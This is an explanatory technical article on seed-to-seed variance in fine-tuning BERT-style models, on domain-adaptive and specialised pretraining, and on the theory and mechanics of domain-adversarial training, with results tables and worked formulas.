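Mosbach and colleagues recommended bias correction, a small learning rate, warm-up and 20 passes over a small dataset. They compared this recipe with the standard one and with Mixout, which randomly restores pretrained weights during training to limit forgetting. The table gives the mean over 25 seeds, with the standard deviation in brackets. CoLA's score is a correlation, scaled so that guessing gets 0 and a perfect model gets 100.

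| Task | Standard recipe | Mixout | Corrected, longer recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 50.9 (4.5) | 65.3 (7.9) | 67.3 (2.7) |
| MRPC | 84.0 (3.9) | 87.8 (3.8) | 90.3 (0.8) |
| CoLA | 45.6 (25.6) | 51.9 (20.9) | 62.1 (1.8) |

The standard recipe's average score on RTE was below the 53% that comes from always giving the most common answer. Mixout had the best single RTE run, at 74.4%, compared with 71.1% for the corrected recipe's best run. Comparing only the best runs would therefore have favored Mixout, the less reliable method.

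Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) independently reached the same diagnosis in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*. They fine-tuned the larger BERT with 50 seeds per task, with and without bias correction. Without it, 48% of RTE runs scored below 55%, and adding it sharply reduced the spread on all four small tasks. When they retested earlier stabilising methods with the corrected optimiser, Mixout gave inconsistent gains and two kinds of weight decay gave no visible gains. Those methods had probably been compensating for the missing bias correction. Training first on MNLI, a large labelled set of sentence pairs, still raised RTE accuracy from 69.5% to 81.8%, but it requires those extra labels.

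They also found that average scores rose on every dataset when they replaced between one and six of BERT's top layers, along with the small layer that summarises the passage, with random weights before fine-tuning. With only 1,000 MNLI examples, accuracy went from 52.2% to 66.4% and the standard deviation fell from 4.2 points to 0.6. This is relevant to negative transfer, since it means some of the pretrained layers were a worse starting point than random ones, probably because they had specialised in predicting hidden words. Replacing too many layers lowered performance, so the lower ones were still useful. Longer training closed most of the gap on MNLI, with accuracy reaching 67.5% without replacement and 68.8% with it.

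### Equal training loss, different accuracy

Results can vary even when no run fails. Mosbach and colleagues trained BERT on RTE for 20 passes over the training data and examined ten successful runs. All ten reached a training loss near zero, but their accuracy on new examples still differed noticeably. The researchers saw no sign of overfitting across 450 models trained with various settings, even at a training loss of 0.00001.

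Part of the spread between runs comes from the test set. Two equally good models will get different questions right, so their scores will differ on a small test. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) separates this effect from real differences in quality by fine-tuning a smaller and a larger BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC. The smaller BERT's test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimate for an unlimited test set was only 0.21. Picking its best seeds on validation data therefore barely helped, and the top 15% beat the average by only 0.09 points on the test set. For the larger BERT, the standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of its spread came from real differences in quality between runs.

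### Runs that differ only on unfamiliar data

Fine-tuning runs that agree closely on the standard test set can differ greatly elsewhere. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the smaller BERT 100 times on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the output layer's starting weights and the order of the data. On new MNLI examples, the runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of runs gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

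McCoy and colleagues then tested the same models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which common shortcuts give wrong answers. Models trained on MNLI tend to treat a sentence as implying any other sentence made from the same words, but "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this one, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with an average of 19%. Across all pairs with misleading word overlap, it ranged from 5% to 55%, while random guessing would score 50%. Some runs had learned something about who did what to whom, while others were consistently wrong.

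The optimiser fixes probably would not solve this. MNLI is large, and Zhang and colleagues found that bias correction made no difference on the full dataset. McCoy and colleagues suggest that many solutions fit the training data equally well, and that small random differences early in training determine which one a run reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later work on the same 100 models that fits this idea. The models that used the shortcut and those that did not fell into separate low-error regions, with higher error between them.

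Variation between runs is a serious practical problem under source-target shift. A shop that fine-tunes on book reviews and has no labelled kettle reviews can only choose between runs by their scores on book reviews. If those scores are all within a point of each other, they give almost no indication of which run will do best on kettle reviews.

### Adapters as a stabiliser

Another way to limit the spread is to train less of the network. Han, Pang and Wu (2021), in *Robust Transfer Learning with Pretrained Language Models through Adapters*, froze the smaller BERT and trained only adapters inserted in each layer. Over ten seeds on RTE, the scores varied much less than with full fine-tuning. The researchers suggest this may be because gradients did not vanish with adapters. The evidence for this explanation is thin, because gradients in their full fine-tuning runs shrank even in the output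 layer, which also happens when a model has simply fitted its training data.

Adapters were more stable, but on their own they scored lower than full fine-tuning on eight of nine GLUE tasks, for example 61.7% against 65.7% on RTE. They matched or beat full fine-tuning on all nine only after extra masked-word training on the task's own text, which the fully fine-tuned models in that comparison did not get.

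Training fewer weights does not guarantee stable results. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 400-million-weight encoder to recognise unsafe prompts, with 15 seeds per method. At conventional learning rates, LoRA had a standard deviation of 1.99 points, against 0.39 for full fine-tuning, which trains about fifty times as many weights. They then searched for the best learning rate for each method, which was a quarter of the original in both cases. At those rates, LoRA's standard deviation fell to 0.65 and its 2-point accuracy deficit disappeared. The learning rate mattered more than the number of weights trained, much as it had with BERT in 2020.

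### Does the problem persist in newer models?

With plenty of data and sensible settings, current models' results often vary very little between seeds. *AQLoRA* reports standard deviations of 0.11 and 0.19 points for two methods on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* (2026) reports about 0.1 on MNLI. Each figure comes from only three runs.

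Collapsed runs still happen in harder conditions. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned the larger RoBERTa on 13 tasks with five seeds each. They label their figures as variances, but their formula takes a square root, so the figures are standard deviations. The standard deviation on one version of RTE was therefore 18.2 points, not 4.3, around a mean of 69.6%. Three runs near 85% and two near 50% would give almost the same numbers, so some runs probably failed outright. Any two runs agreed on only 72% of the RTE examples, against 98% on SST.

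Much larger models can collapse as well. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that Llama-2, trained on data with 40% of the labels flipped, either handled the noise well or collapsed, depending on the seed. The low-scoring run of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's 35-billion-weight Greek model did badly partly because it left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two seeds. The language the model reasoned in did not change with the seed.

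Safety measurements also vary between runs. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), one small Llama model, fine-tuned five times on the same harmless instructions, scored between 0.73 and 0.82 for harmfulness. Fine-tuning made every model more harmful than its base, but the size of the increase varied between runs.

### How many runs a one-point difference needs

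Suppose that two methods differ by one point, and that a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. The formula that Kirouane and Petrocheilos used needs 0.84 in place of 1.28 for the lower power. With a standard deviation of 0.7 points, each method needs

$$n = 2\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\times 0.7}{1}\right)^2 \approx 7.7$$

or 8 runs. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the same sum gives 35.3, or 36 runs. The spread roughly doubles and the cost rises more than fourfold, because the deviation enters as a square. The formula can also be turned round, as Alderete and colleagues do, to give the smallest difference that a fixed number of runs can reliably detect.

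| Standard deviation | Runs per method, 80% power | Runs per method, 90% power | Smallest detectable difference with 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8 | 11 | 1.2 points |
| 1.5 | 36 | 48 | 2.7 points |
| 2.7 (BERT on RTE, corrected recipe) | 115 | 154 | 4.8 points |

Even with the 2020 fixes, the 25 seeds that Mosbach and colleagues used were too few to reliably detect a one-point difference on RTE. Domain-adversarial training adds more variance, so it needs even more runs.

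These counts are minimums. The formula assumes that the standard deviation is known, but a handful of runs estimates it badly. In the *AQLoRA* experiments, one method's variance looked 71 times larger than the other's after three seeds each, and a fourth seed cut the ratio to 1.9. The formula also assumes that scores cluster around one average. If some runs collapse, the average mostly reflects how many did, so it makes more sense to count the failures and fix the learning rate before making comparisons.

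Many papers still compare single runs. Alderete and colleagues cite a simulation in which such comparisons falsely showed an improvement about one time in ten and missed three out of four real improvements.

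## Does pretraining on data closer to the target remove the problem?

Pretraining on data closer to the target usually helps, though often by only a point or two. However, some data that look close give worse results than data that look distant, and a very small corpus of close text may be too small to learn from.

| Option | Data it needs | Training it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the general model | Labelled examples only | Fine-tuning |
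| Continue its pretraining on target text | Unlabelled target text, from kilobytes to tens of gigabytes | From a few hundred extra steps to as many as the original pretraining |
| Pretrain a new model on domain text alone | Billions of words from the domain | A full pretraining run |
| Mix domain text into general pretraining | A general corpus and, ideally, hundreds of millions of domain tokens | A full pretraining run |

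### Continuing pretraining on target text

In *Don't Stop Pretraining* (2020), Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues took RoBERTa, which had been pretrained on 160 gigabytes of varied English text, and continued its pretraining on text from one of four domains. They made one pass through each domain's corpus, which had 2 to 8 billion tokens. As a control, they also continued pretraining on an unrelated domain, such as product reviews for a chemistry task. Another version needed much less compute because it used only the text of the task's training set, without labels.

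The table gives F1 scores after fine-tuning, averaged over five seeds. F1 balances missed answers against false alarms, and 100 is perfect.

| Task | No extra pretraining | Matching domain | Unrelated domain | Task's own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical–protein relations | 81.9 | 84.2 | 79.4 | 82.6 |
| Sentence roles in medical abstracts | 87.2 | 87.6 | 86.9 | 87.7 |
| Purpose of a citation | 63.0 | 75.4 | 66.4 | 67.4 |
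| Relations in computer science papers | 77.3 | 80.8 | 79.2 | 79.3 |
| Partisan news | 86.6 | 88.2 | 76.4 | 90.4 |
| News topics | 93.9 | 93.9 | 93.5 | 94.5 |
| Helpfulness of reviews | 65.1 | 66.5 | 65.1 | 68.5 |
| Film reviews | 95.0 | 95.4 | 94.1 | 95.5 |

Further pretraining on text from the target domain never lowered the average score. It helped most in biomedicine and computer science, whose common words overlapped least with those of RoBERTa's pretraining corpus. On the four tasks with at least 18,000 labelled examples, it added 1.4 points or less. The 12-point gain on the citation task is uncertain, because the test set has only 139 examples and the unadapted model's scores had a standard deviation of 5.8 points across seeds.

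Extra pretraining on unrelated text caused negative transfer, lowering the score on five of the eight tasks by as much as 10 points. The gains therefore do not come simply from pretraining on more text.

A label such as "biomedicine" is also too broad to show how close the pretraining data is to the target. After extra pretraining on the medical abstracts, the model scored 80.4 on chemical–protein relations, lower than with no extra pretraining, although both datasets come from biomedical papers. A shop that wants to classify kettle reviews should probably collect unlabelled kettle reviews before general retail text.

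### Starting again on domain text alone

In *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing*, Gu, Tinn and colleagues (2020) argued that a general model is a poor starting point when domain text is plentiful, because continued pretraining keeps the general model's vocabulary and starts from weights that further training may not fully correct. They pretrained PubMedBERT, a network the size of the smaller BERT, from random weights on 14 million biomedical abstracts, about 3.2 billion words. Training took five days on 16 GPUs. They tested the model on BLURB, a benchmark of 13 biomedical datasets.

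| Pretraining text | Vocabulary | BLURB score |
|---|---|---|
| General (BERT) | General | 76.11 |
| General, then biomedical (BioBERT) | General | 80.34 |
| General, then biomedical | Biomedical | 80.03 |
| Biomedical, half the computing | Biomedical | 80.23 |
| Biomedical (PubMedBERT) | Biomedical | 81.16 |

Training on biomedical text added about 4 to 5 points, whether the model started with it or with general text. The evidence that starting with general text did harm is weak. With the same vocabulary and the same amount of computing, PubMedBERT, which trained only on biomedical text, beat the model that started with general text by 1.13 points. All of that margin comes from three datasets, with 20, 140 and 500 test items, and the two models were about even on the other ten.

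The way words were hidden during training mattered more than the starting point. PubMedBERT learned by predicting whole hidden words. When Gu and colleagues hid pieces of words instead, its score fell to 79.62, below BioBERT's. Their results show that general text brought no visible benefit in a field with billions of words of its own, but they don't show that it did harm.

Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts*, ran a similar comparison and found that training from random weights was much worse than continuing from the released weights. They collected 18.5 billion tokens of bug reports, forum posts and similar writing, with the code removed. For each of 12 general architectures, with 108 million to 3.2 billion weights, they used 3.3 billion tokens either to continue from the released weights or to start from random weights with a new vocabulary. They then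 fine-tuned the models on 20 software-engineering tasks.

Continuing to pretrain the released models raised their average score by 1.5 points, while pretraining from scratch gave an average 9.4 points below theirs. Two of the larger encoders scored only about 21 out of 100 when pretrained from scratch, and without them the average loss is about 3.5 points. The gains from continued pretraining are uncertain because Peña and Herbold used one seed throughout, and only 2 of the 32 comparisons with the released models were decisive in a statistical test across tasks.

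The two studies differed greatly in how much they trained the models that started from random weights. PubMedBERT's run processed 512 million passages, while the 3.3 billion tokens used for Peña and Herbold's BERT model make about 6.4 million 512-token passages, roughly one-eightieth as many. Peña and Herbold also used a peak learning rate of 0.00001, typical for adjusting a trained network, both for training from random weights and for continuing from a released model. Gu and colleagues used a rate 60 times higher, though with much larger batches. Peña and Herbold's models that started from random weights were probably undertrained. When the smaller RoBERTa architecture got 11.7 billion tokens, the model trained from random weights scored 73.3, compared with 71.1 for the released model and 73.5 for the one that continued from it.

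General pretraining can be worth keeping even when it is in another language. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) compares two models with the same architecture. One started from random weights, trained on 120 billion tokens of Portuguese and scored 11.7 on a Portuguese benchmark. The other started from a mainly English model, trained on half as many Portuguese tokens and scored 27.1. Similarly, *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) reports that a French medical model that continued from general French pretraining was competitive with one pretrained from scratch on 7 gigabytes of medical text, and took a fraction of the compute.

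### Specialist language and hard tasks

Early legal models gained little from domain pretraining, even though the distinctive language of law should make it useful. In *When Does Pretraining Help?*, Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2021) suspected that the test tasks were too easy or not specific enough to law. They built a harder one, CaseHOLD, from more than 53,000 passages in US court decisions. Each passage cites a case, and the model must pick the statement of what that case decided from five similar options.

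They also added a control that many studies lack. Continued pretraining gives a model more training as well as different text, so they trained one BERT for another million steps on Wikipedia. They compared it with a BERT trained for another million steps on court decisions, and with a model trained from scratch for 2 million steps on court decisions, with its own legal vocabulary. The table gives F1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

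| Task | BERT | More Wikipedia | Court decisions added | New legal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a sentence overrule an earlier case? | 0.958 | 0.958 | 0.963 | 0.974 |
| Is a consumer contract term unfair? | 0.722 | 0.773 | 0.750 | 0.787 |
| CaseHOLD | 0.613 | 0.623 | 0.680 | 0.695 |

Pretraining on legal text made a large difference only on CaseHOLD, where the language is highly specialised and the task is hard. Sentences that overrule a case often contain obvious words such as "overrule", so BERT had little room to improve at detecting them. On consumer contracts, which differ from court decisions, more pretraining on Wikipedia gave a higher score than pretraining on court decisions, though the margins of error overlap. Without the Wikipedia control, the 2.8-point gain after pretraining on court decisions would have seemed to come from the legal text.

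The benefit also depended on how many labelled examples the models had. On CaseHOLD, pretraining on court decisions raised the score by 17.6 points when the models had one labelled example, and by much less when they had thousands. Each million steps of pretraining took about 64 GPU core-days, which is hard to justify when the task is easy and labels are plentiful.

### Mixing domain text into general pretraining

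Continued pretraining uses the domain text only after general pretraining. In March 2026, researchers tested a different schedule, which they call specialised pretraining. They mixed a little domain text into general pretraining from the start, then fine-tuned on the same text as usual. They used three domains (music notation, chemistry and mathematical proofs) with about 300 million tokens each. Their models had 1 billion weights and trained on 200 billion tokens, of which up to 5% came from one domain. At 5%, each domain text appears about 33 times in training.

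The control was the same network, pretrained only on general text and then fine-tuned on the domain. The researchers stopped all fine-tuning when the error on held-out domain text began to rise. They also fine-tuned a network with 3 billion weights, pretrained only on general text.

| Domain | Cut in error (loss) on unseen text | Saving in pretraining tokens for equal error | Share of the gap to the 3-billion-weight model closed |
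|---|---|---|---|
| Music notation | 2.0% | 1.75 times fewer | 81% |
| Proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times fewer | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times fewer | 23% |

A share above 100% means the smaller model did better, so the 1-billion-weight model beat the standard 3-billion-weight one only on proofs. It came close on music but was well behind on chemistry, probably the domain most like web text. Including domain text in pretraining would presumably have improved the larger model too, because the benefit grew with model size.

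The researchers also directly varied how close the pretraining data was to the target, using English-to-Japanese translation. As they cut the Japanese share of the general pretraining text from 10% to 0.1%, the benefit of adding translated sentences early rose from about 2% to 5%.

They attribute the benefit to less overfitting. A model trained only on a small domain corpus starts to memorise it after about five passes. When the domain text is mixed with general text during pretraining, the model can see it dozens of times before memorising does much damage. The model then has less left to learn in fine-tuning, so it changes less and forgets less of its general knowledge.

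Too much repetition eventually does harm, and the researchers fitted equations to predict when. Let $T$ be the number of pretraining tokens. For a fixed share of domain text, they model the error on unseen domain text as

$$L(T) = \underbrace{A\,T^{-a} + C}_{\text{error on training text}} + \underbrace{G\,T^{\,g}}_{\text{overfitting}}$$

with $a > 0$ and $0 < g < 1$. The first part falls as training goes on. The second is the gap between the error on unseen text and the error on training text, which keeps growing as the domain text repeats. Setting the derivative to zero gives the point where further pretraining starts to make the model worse on the domain:

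$$T^* = \left(\frac{aA}{gG}\right)^{1/(a+g)}$$

If $a+g$ were 0.7, for example, halving the overfitting coefficient $G$ would make the turning point come about 2.7 times later. A larger share of domain text makes the gap grow faster, so the turning point comes sooner. The best share therefore shrinks as the pretraining run gets longer.

The researchers let $a$, $g$, $C$ and $G$ vary with the domain share, fitted the equations to music runs with shares up to 5%, and predicted a run at 10%. They correctly predicted a turning point near 70 billion tokens. Fine-tuning lowers the error further by an amount that also follows a power law in $T$. After adding that term, they forecast that a 2% share would overtake a 5% share at about 280 billion tokens, which agreed with their longer runs. A developer can in principle choose the share from a few small runs, though the fits come from one kind of network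 and three domains.

Specialised pretraining fails when the domain corpus is tiny. With only 3 million music tokens, even a 0.1% share of a 200-billion-token run repeats the corpus 67 times, and the benefit can turn negative. With 30 million tokens, adding the music only in the last 20 billion tokens of the run worked better. The method also requires a whole pretraining run. The researchers estimate that a small specialised model becomes cheaper than a fine-tuned model three times its size only after processing about a trillion tokens, far more than a shop's reviews would require.

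Developers who cannot pretrain from the start can still keep some general text in the later stages. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) reports that small models switched entirely to code or mathematics did worse than models that kept a mixture, both on the new domain and on general text. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) measures the benefit in effective data, the number of target tokens an ordinary schedule would need to reach the same error. Adding general text back in raised that number by up to 2.06 times. UDALM, a method for unsupervised domain adaptation, takes a related approach by keeping masked-word prediction on target text in the fine-tuning objective.

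In the specialised-pretraining experiments, replaying general text during fine-tuning slowed overfitting, but those models still did worse than the ones trained on domain data early.

### Close data that do worse than distant data

Experiments on medical images clearly show that pretraining on data closer to the target is not always better. In *From pre-training to downstream performance*, Krones (2026) fine-tuned a small vision transformer to recognise 14 conditions in chest X-rays. Some versions started from weights trained on ImageNet, and some of those were pretrained further on 100,000 medical images of a single type. The table gives the average AUROC over five seeds.

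| Pretraining | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.648 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.778 |
| ImageNet, then chest X-rays from another collection | 0.804 |
| ImageNet, then retinal scans | 0.773 |
| ImageNet, then chest CT scans | 0.761 |

Chest CT scans show the same organs as chest X-rays, yet pretraining on them lowered the score by more than pretraining on retinal scans did. Krones suggests that the network forgot useful features from ImageNet. The CT images may also have been less varied than you would expect from their number, because Krones counted each slice of a three-dimensional scan as a separate image. Every kind of pretraining gave a better score than no pretraining, so the CT scans hurt only in comparison with pretraining on ImageNet alone.

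Distant data can also be surprisingly useful. In *Borrowed Models & Synthetic Pre-Training*, Wu, Mikuni and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate the mass of a small galaxy from its stellar stream, the trail of stars that a larger galaxy's gravity pulls out of it. The network's input was the positions of the stars in simulated streams. They pretrained one architecture, with 1.4 million weights, in several ways. In the table, 1 is a perfect score and 0 is no better than always predicting the average mass.

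| Pretraining | 24 streams | 60 streams | 180 streams | 600 streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.536 | 0.767 | 0.951 | 0.973 |
| A billion simulated particle jets | 0.845 | 0.883 | 0.950 | 0.965 |
| Particle jets, then simulated universes | 0.895 | 0.908 | 0.955 | 0.963 |
| Random points in round clouds | 0.751 | 0.898 | 0.944 | 0.963 |
| Stellar streams, predicting their length | 0.569 | 0.566 | 0.900 | 0.975 |

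Pretraining on particle jets, which are sprays of debris from collisions in physics experiments, gave the network a large advantage when it had few streams to learn from, even though jets have nothing to do with galaxies. Pretraining on streams themselves, but with a different quantity to predict, did worse than no pretraining at 60 and 180 streams. This happened even though the two tasks look close, since a stream's length rises with the mass of its original galaxy.

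The deficit at 60 streams is within the noise, because the uncertainty on that score is 0.16. The deficit at 180 is clearer (0.900 ± 0.013 against 0.951 ± 0.004), and pretraining to predict the width of the stream in either of two other directions also scored below the control. Some of the deficit may come from tuning, because Wu and colleagues tried five learning rates for the network trained from scratch and only one for the pretrained networks.

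Closeness in subject matter cannot explain these results, and nobody yet knows what does. No single kind of pretraining was best on every problem. On a different problem, estimating properties of the whole universe from simulations, Wu and colleagues found that particle jets were among the weaker choices for pretraining. The best was 50,000 artificial point clouds drawn from a simple statistical distribution. With more task data, the choice of pretraining stopped mattering in both problems.

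### Corpus size against closeness

A small pretraining corpus can work better than a much larger one if it is close enough to the target. Gururangan and colleagues limited the medical-abstract task to 500 labels and compared corpora of different sizes.

| Extra pretraining text | Size | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79.3 |
| The 500 labelled examples, without labels | 80 KB | 79.8 |
| Similar sentences picked from biomedical papers | 24 MB | 81.7 |
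| Biomedical papers | 47 GB | 82.5 |
| Other abstracts from the same collection | 27 MB | 83.4 |

Pretraining on the 27 megabytes of text from the task's own collection worked better than pretraining on a biomedical corpus more than a thousand times larger. The 500 examples were the closest text, but they barely helped because there was so little of it. Using both the biomedical papers and the same-collection abstracts gave 83.8, only slightly better than the abstracts alone.

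Gu and colleagues found a similar limit when they added full papers to PubMedBERT's training abstracts, increasing the text fivefold. The BLURB score fell from 81.16 to 81.01, and 60% more training raised it only to 81.50. They suggest that full papers are noisier and slightly less similar to the test tasks, most of which use abstracts.

Careful selection can make up for less data in larger models too. *OPUS* (2026) describes a method that chooses text during training. In continued pretraining of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on scientific text, half a billion tokens chosen this way gave better results than 3 billion random ones.

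Results on medical images are mixed. *General Methods Make Great Domain-specific Foundation Models* (2025) reports that models pretrained on about 2 million fetal ultrasound images beat larger models pretrained on far more photographs. For retinal images, *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* (2025) reports that general models with 27 to 29 million weights were good enough for most tasks. A specialised model with 303 million weights did better only at grading the severity of diabetic eye disease, the hardest task, much as legal pretraining helped mainly on CaseHOLD.

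## What is domain-adversarial training supposed to do?

Domain-adversarial training is meant to make a classifier trained on labelled source data work on unlabelled target data. It trains a network to represent the two kinds of data so similarly that a second network cannot tell them apart. The theorem behind the method bounds the target error by a sum of three terms. Training is designed to reduce two of them but can increase the third, so it can succeed at reducing those two and still produce a poor target classifier.

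### The bound behind the method

In unsupervised domain adaptation, the shop has labelled book reviews but only unlabelled kettle reviews. Continued pretraining also uses the kettle reviews, but it never compares them with the book reviews.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a source-trained classifier can do on the target:

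$$R_T(h) \le R_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + C$$

Here $h$ is any classifier from a chosen family $\mathcal{H}$, such as all linear classifiers on a fixed set of features. $R_S(h)$ is its error rate on the source, which the developer can estimate from the labelled reviews.

The second term measures how far apart the domains are, using the classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$. Two of these classifiers may disagree on different shares of the source and target reviews. The divergence $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ is twice the largest gap between those shares across all pairs. Estimating it requires no true labels, because it compares classifiers only with each other.

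The third term is the combined error of the best joint classifier, the one member of the family that does best on both domains together:

$$C = \min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\left[R_S(h) + R_T(h)\right]$$

The proof compares $h$ with the best joint classifier, $h^*$. On the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement on the target exceeds their disagreement on the source by at most half the divergence. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens at most $R_S(h) + R_S(h^*)$ of the time. Adding the target error of $h^*$, half the divergence, and this last quantity gives the bound.

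Measuring $C$ requires target labels, because $R_T$ is the error on the target. Two sets of kettle reviews could contain the same sentences but have opposite labels. They would look identical to a developer who had only the text, but their values of $C$ could be very different. If $C$ is large, no classifier in the family does well on both domains, so training on the source cannot be expected to produce a good target classifier. People who use the bound usually assume that $C$ is small.

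The bound also says little about any particular model. With $m$ unlabelled examples from each domain, it gains a term for sampling error,

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2v\ln(2m) + \ln(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

where $v$ measures the flexibility of the family and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. A linear classifier on the 768 features of the smaller BERT has $v = 769$. With 2,000 reviews per domain the term is about 10, and an error rate cannot exceed 1. The theorem is useful as a list of things to reduce, but it doesn't certify a BERT classifier.

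### Proxy A-distance

Computing the divergence exactly is usually intractable, but a classifier can approximate it. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, an earlier paper from 2006, proposed training a classifier to tell source examples from target examples and converting its error rate $e$ into a distance:

$$d = 2(1 - 2e)$$

On a set with equal numbers of examples from each domain, $2e$ is the sum of the classifier's error rates on the two domains. The distance is therefore 2 when the classifier is always right and 0 when it guesses at random.

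| Error in telling the domains apart, $e$ | Proxy A-distance, $d$ | Half of $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is roughly what enters the bound, though strictly the bound uses the divergence over pairs of classifiers, which can be larger. Even at $e = 0.25$, the bound allows a target error of 50%, the error rate of random guessing on a balanced two-way task.

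*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova et al., 2015) measured the distance by splitting the source and target representations into two halves, training linear SVMs on one half and using the lowest error on the other. The paper's method reduced the distance on Amazon reviews, as intended. But an older method, which learns features by reconstructing corrupted input, improved transfer even though it increased the distance compared with raw word counts. A large distance therefore makes a large target error possible but not certain.

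### Three networks and a reversed gradient

The method of Ganin and colleagues turns the distance measurement into a training signal. It has three parts:

- The encoder $f$ turns an input into a vector of features.
- The task classifier $c$ predicts the label from that vector.
- The discriminator $D$ predicts from the same vector whether the input came from the source or the target.

Each batch is half source and half target. The task loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ comes from the source half only, since the target half has no labels. The domain loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dom}}$ comes from both halves, because the developer always knows which domain an example came from. Training looks for a solution to

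$$\min_{f,\,c}\ \max_{D}\ \left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(f,c) - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{dom}}(f,D)\right]$$

The minus sign gives the encoder and the discriminator opposing goals. The discriminator maximises the expression by lowering its own loss, so it gets better at separating the domains. The encoder minimises the expression by keeping the task loss low and making the domain loss high, with $\lambda$ setting the weight of the domain loss. Minimising the task loss addresses the first term of the bound and raising the domain loss addresses the second, but the objective does not address $C$.

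Domain-adversarial training is meant to end with the two sets of features having the same distribution, so that the discriminator can do no better than guess, at a loss of about 0.69 per example. But an encoder can push the loss above 0.69 against a fixed discriminator by swapping the two domains' features, which makes every prediction wrong and leaves the domains as separable as before. Karouzos, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos (2021) encountered this solution in *UDALM* when they trained BERT with this method. The maximum over $D$ rules it out in theory, since an optimal discriminator would reverse its answers, but in practice each network takes only a small step at a time.

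Ordinary training code minimises a single loss, but this objective must be minimised over some weights and maximised over others. The gradient reversal layer solves this problem. It has no weights and sits between the encoder and the discriminator. It leaves the features unchanged in the forward pass and flips the sign of the gradient in the backward pass, so one backward pass trains all three parts. In the original version, *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), the layer also multiplies the gradient by $\lambda$.

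Suppose the features are a single number $z$, and the discriminator computes the probability that a review comes from the target as $\sigma(uz)$, where $u$ is the discriminator's weight and $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. With $u = 2$, a book review with $z = -1$ gets a probability of about 0.12, so the discriminator correctly classifies it as coming from the source.

- The gradient of the domain loss with respect to $u$ is $-0.12$. With a step size of 0.1, $u$ rises from 2 to 2.012, and the discriminator separates the domains slightly better.
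- The gradient with respect to $z$ is 0.24. Without the reversal, $z$ would fall to $-1.024$, making the review easier to recognise as a book review. With the reversal and $\lambda = 1$, it rises to $-0.976$, towards the kettle reviews.

### Raising the adversarial weight

Early in training the discriminator knows nothing, so its gradient is mostly noise. Ganin and colleagues therefore raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 as training went on:

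$$\lambda_p = \frac{2}{1+e^{-10p}} - 1$$

Here $p$ is the fraction of training completed. The weight reaches 0.46 after 10% of training, 0.76 after 20% and 0.91 after 30%, so the encoder trains at nearly full adversarial strength for most of the run. The schedule applies only to the encoder's updates. The discriminator trains at full weight from the start so that it learns as quickly as the task classifier.

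Ganin and colleagues did not tune the 10 in the exponent, but some later work still uses it. *Contrast-Informed Augmentation and Domain-Adversarial Training for Adult-to-Neonatal MR Reconstruction Generalization* (2026) uses the same schedule to adapt an MRI reconstruction method from adults to newborns. Kaloga and Kodrasi (2026), in *Discriminator-free adversarial domain adaptation for robust speech classification*, tried values from 1 to 20 in place of the 10. Karouzos and colleagues tried the rising schedule on BERT along with constant weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and used 0.01, a hundredth of the schedule's final value.

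### Where the parts attach to BERT

BERT places a CLS token at the start of every passage, and the last layer's output vector for that token, 768 numbers in the smaller BERT, serves as the summary of the passage. Ordinary fine-tuning feeds this vector to the task classifier. *Domain Adversarial Fine-Tuning as an Effective Regularizer* (Vernikos, Margatina et al., 2020) also feeds it to the discriminator, through the gradient reversal layer.

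| Part | Input | Examples that train it | Direction of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder: all of BERT | Text of the review | Source and target | Lower task loss, higher domain loss |
| Task classifier: one linear layer | CLS vector | Labelled source | Lower task loss |
| Discriminator: one linear layer | CLS vector, through the reversal layer | Source and target, labelled by domain | Lower domain loss |

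After training, the developer discards the discriminator and uses BERT with the task classifier alone.

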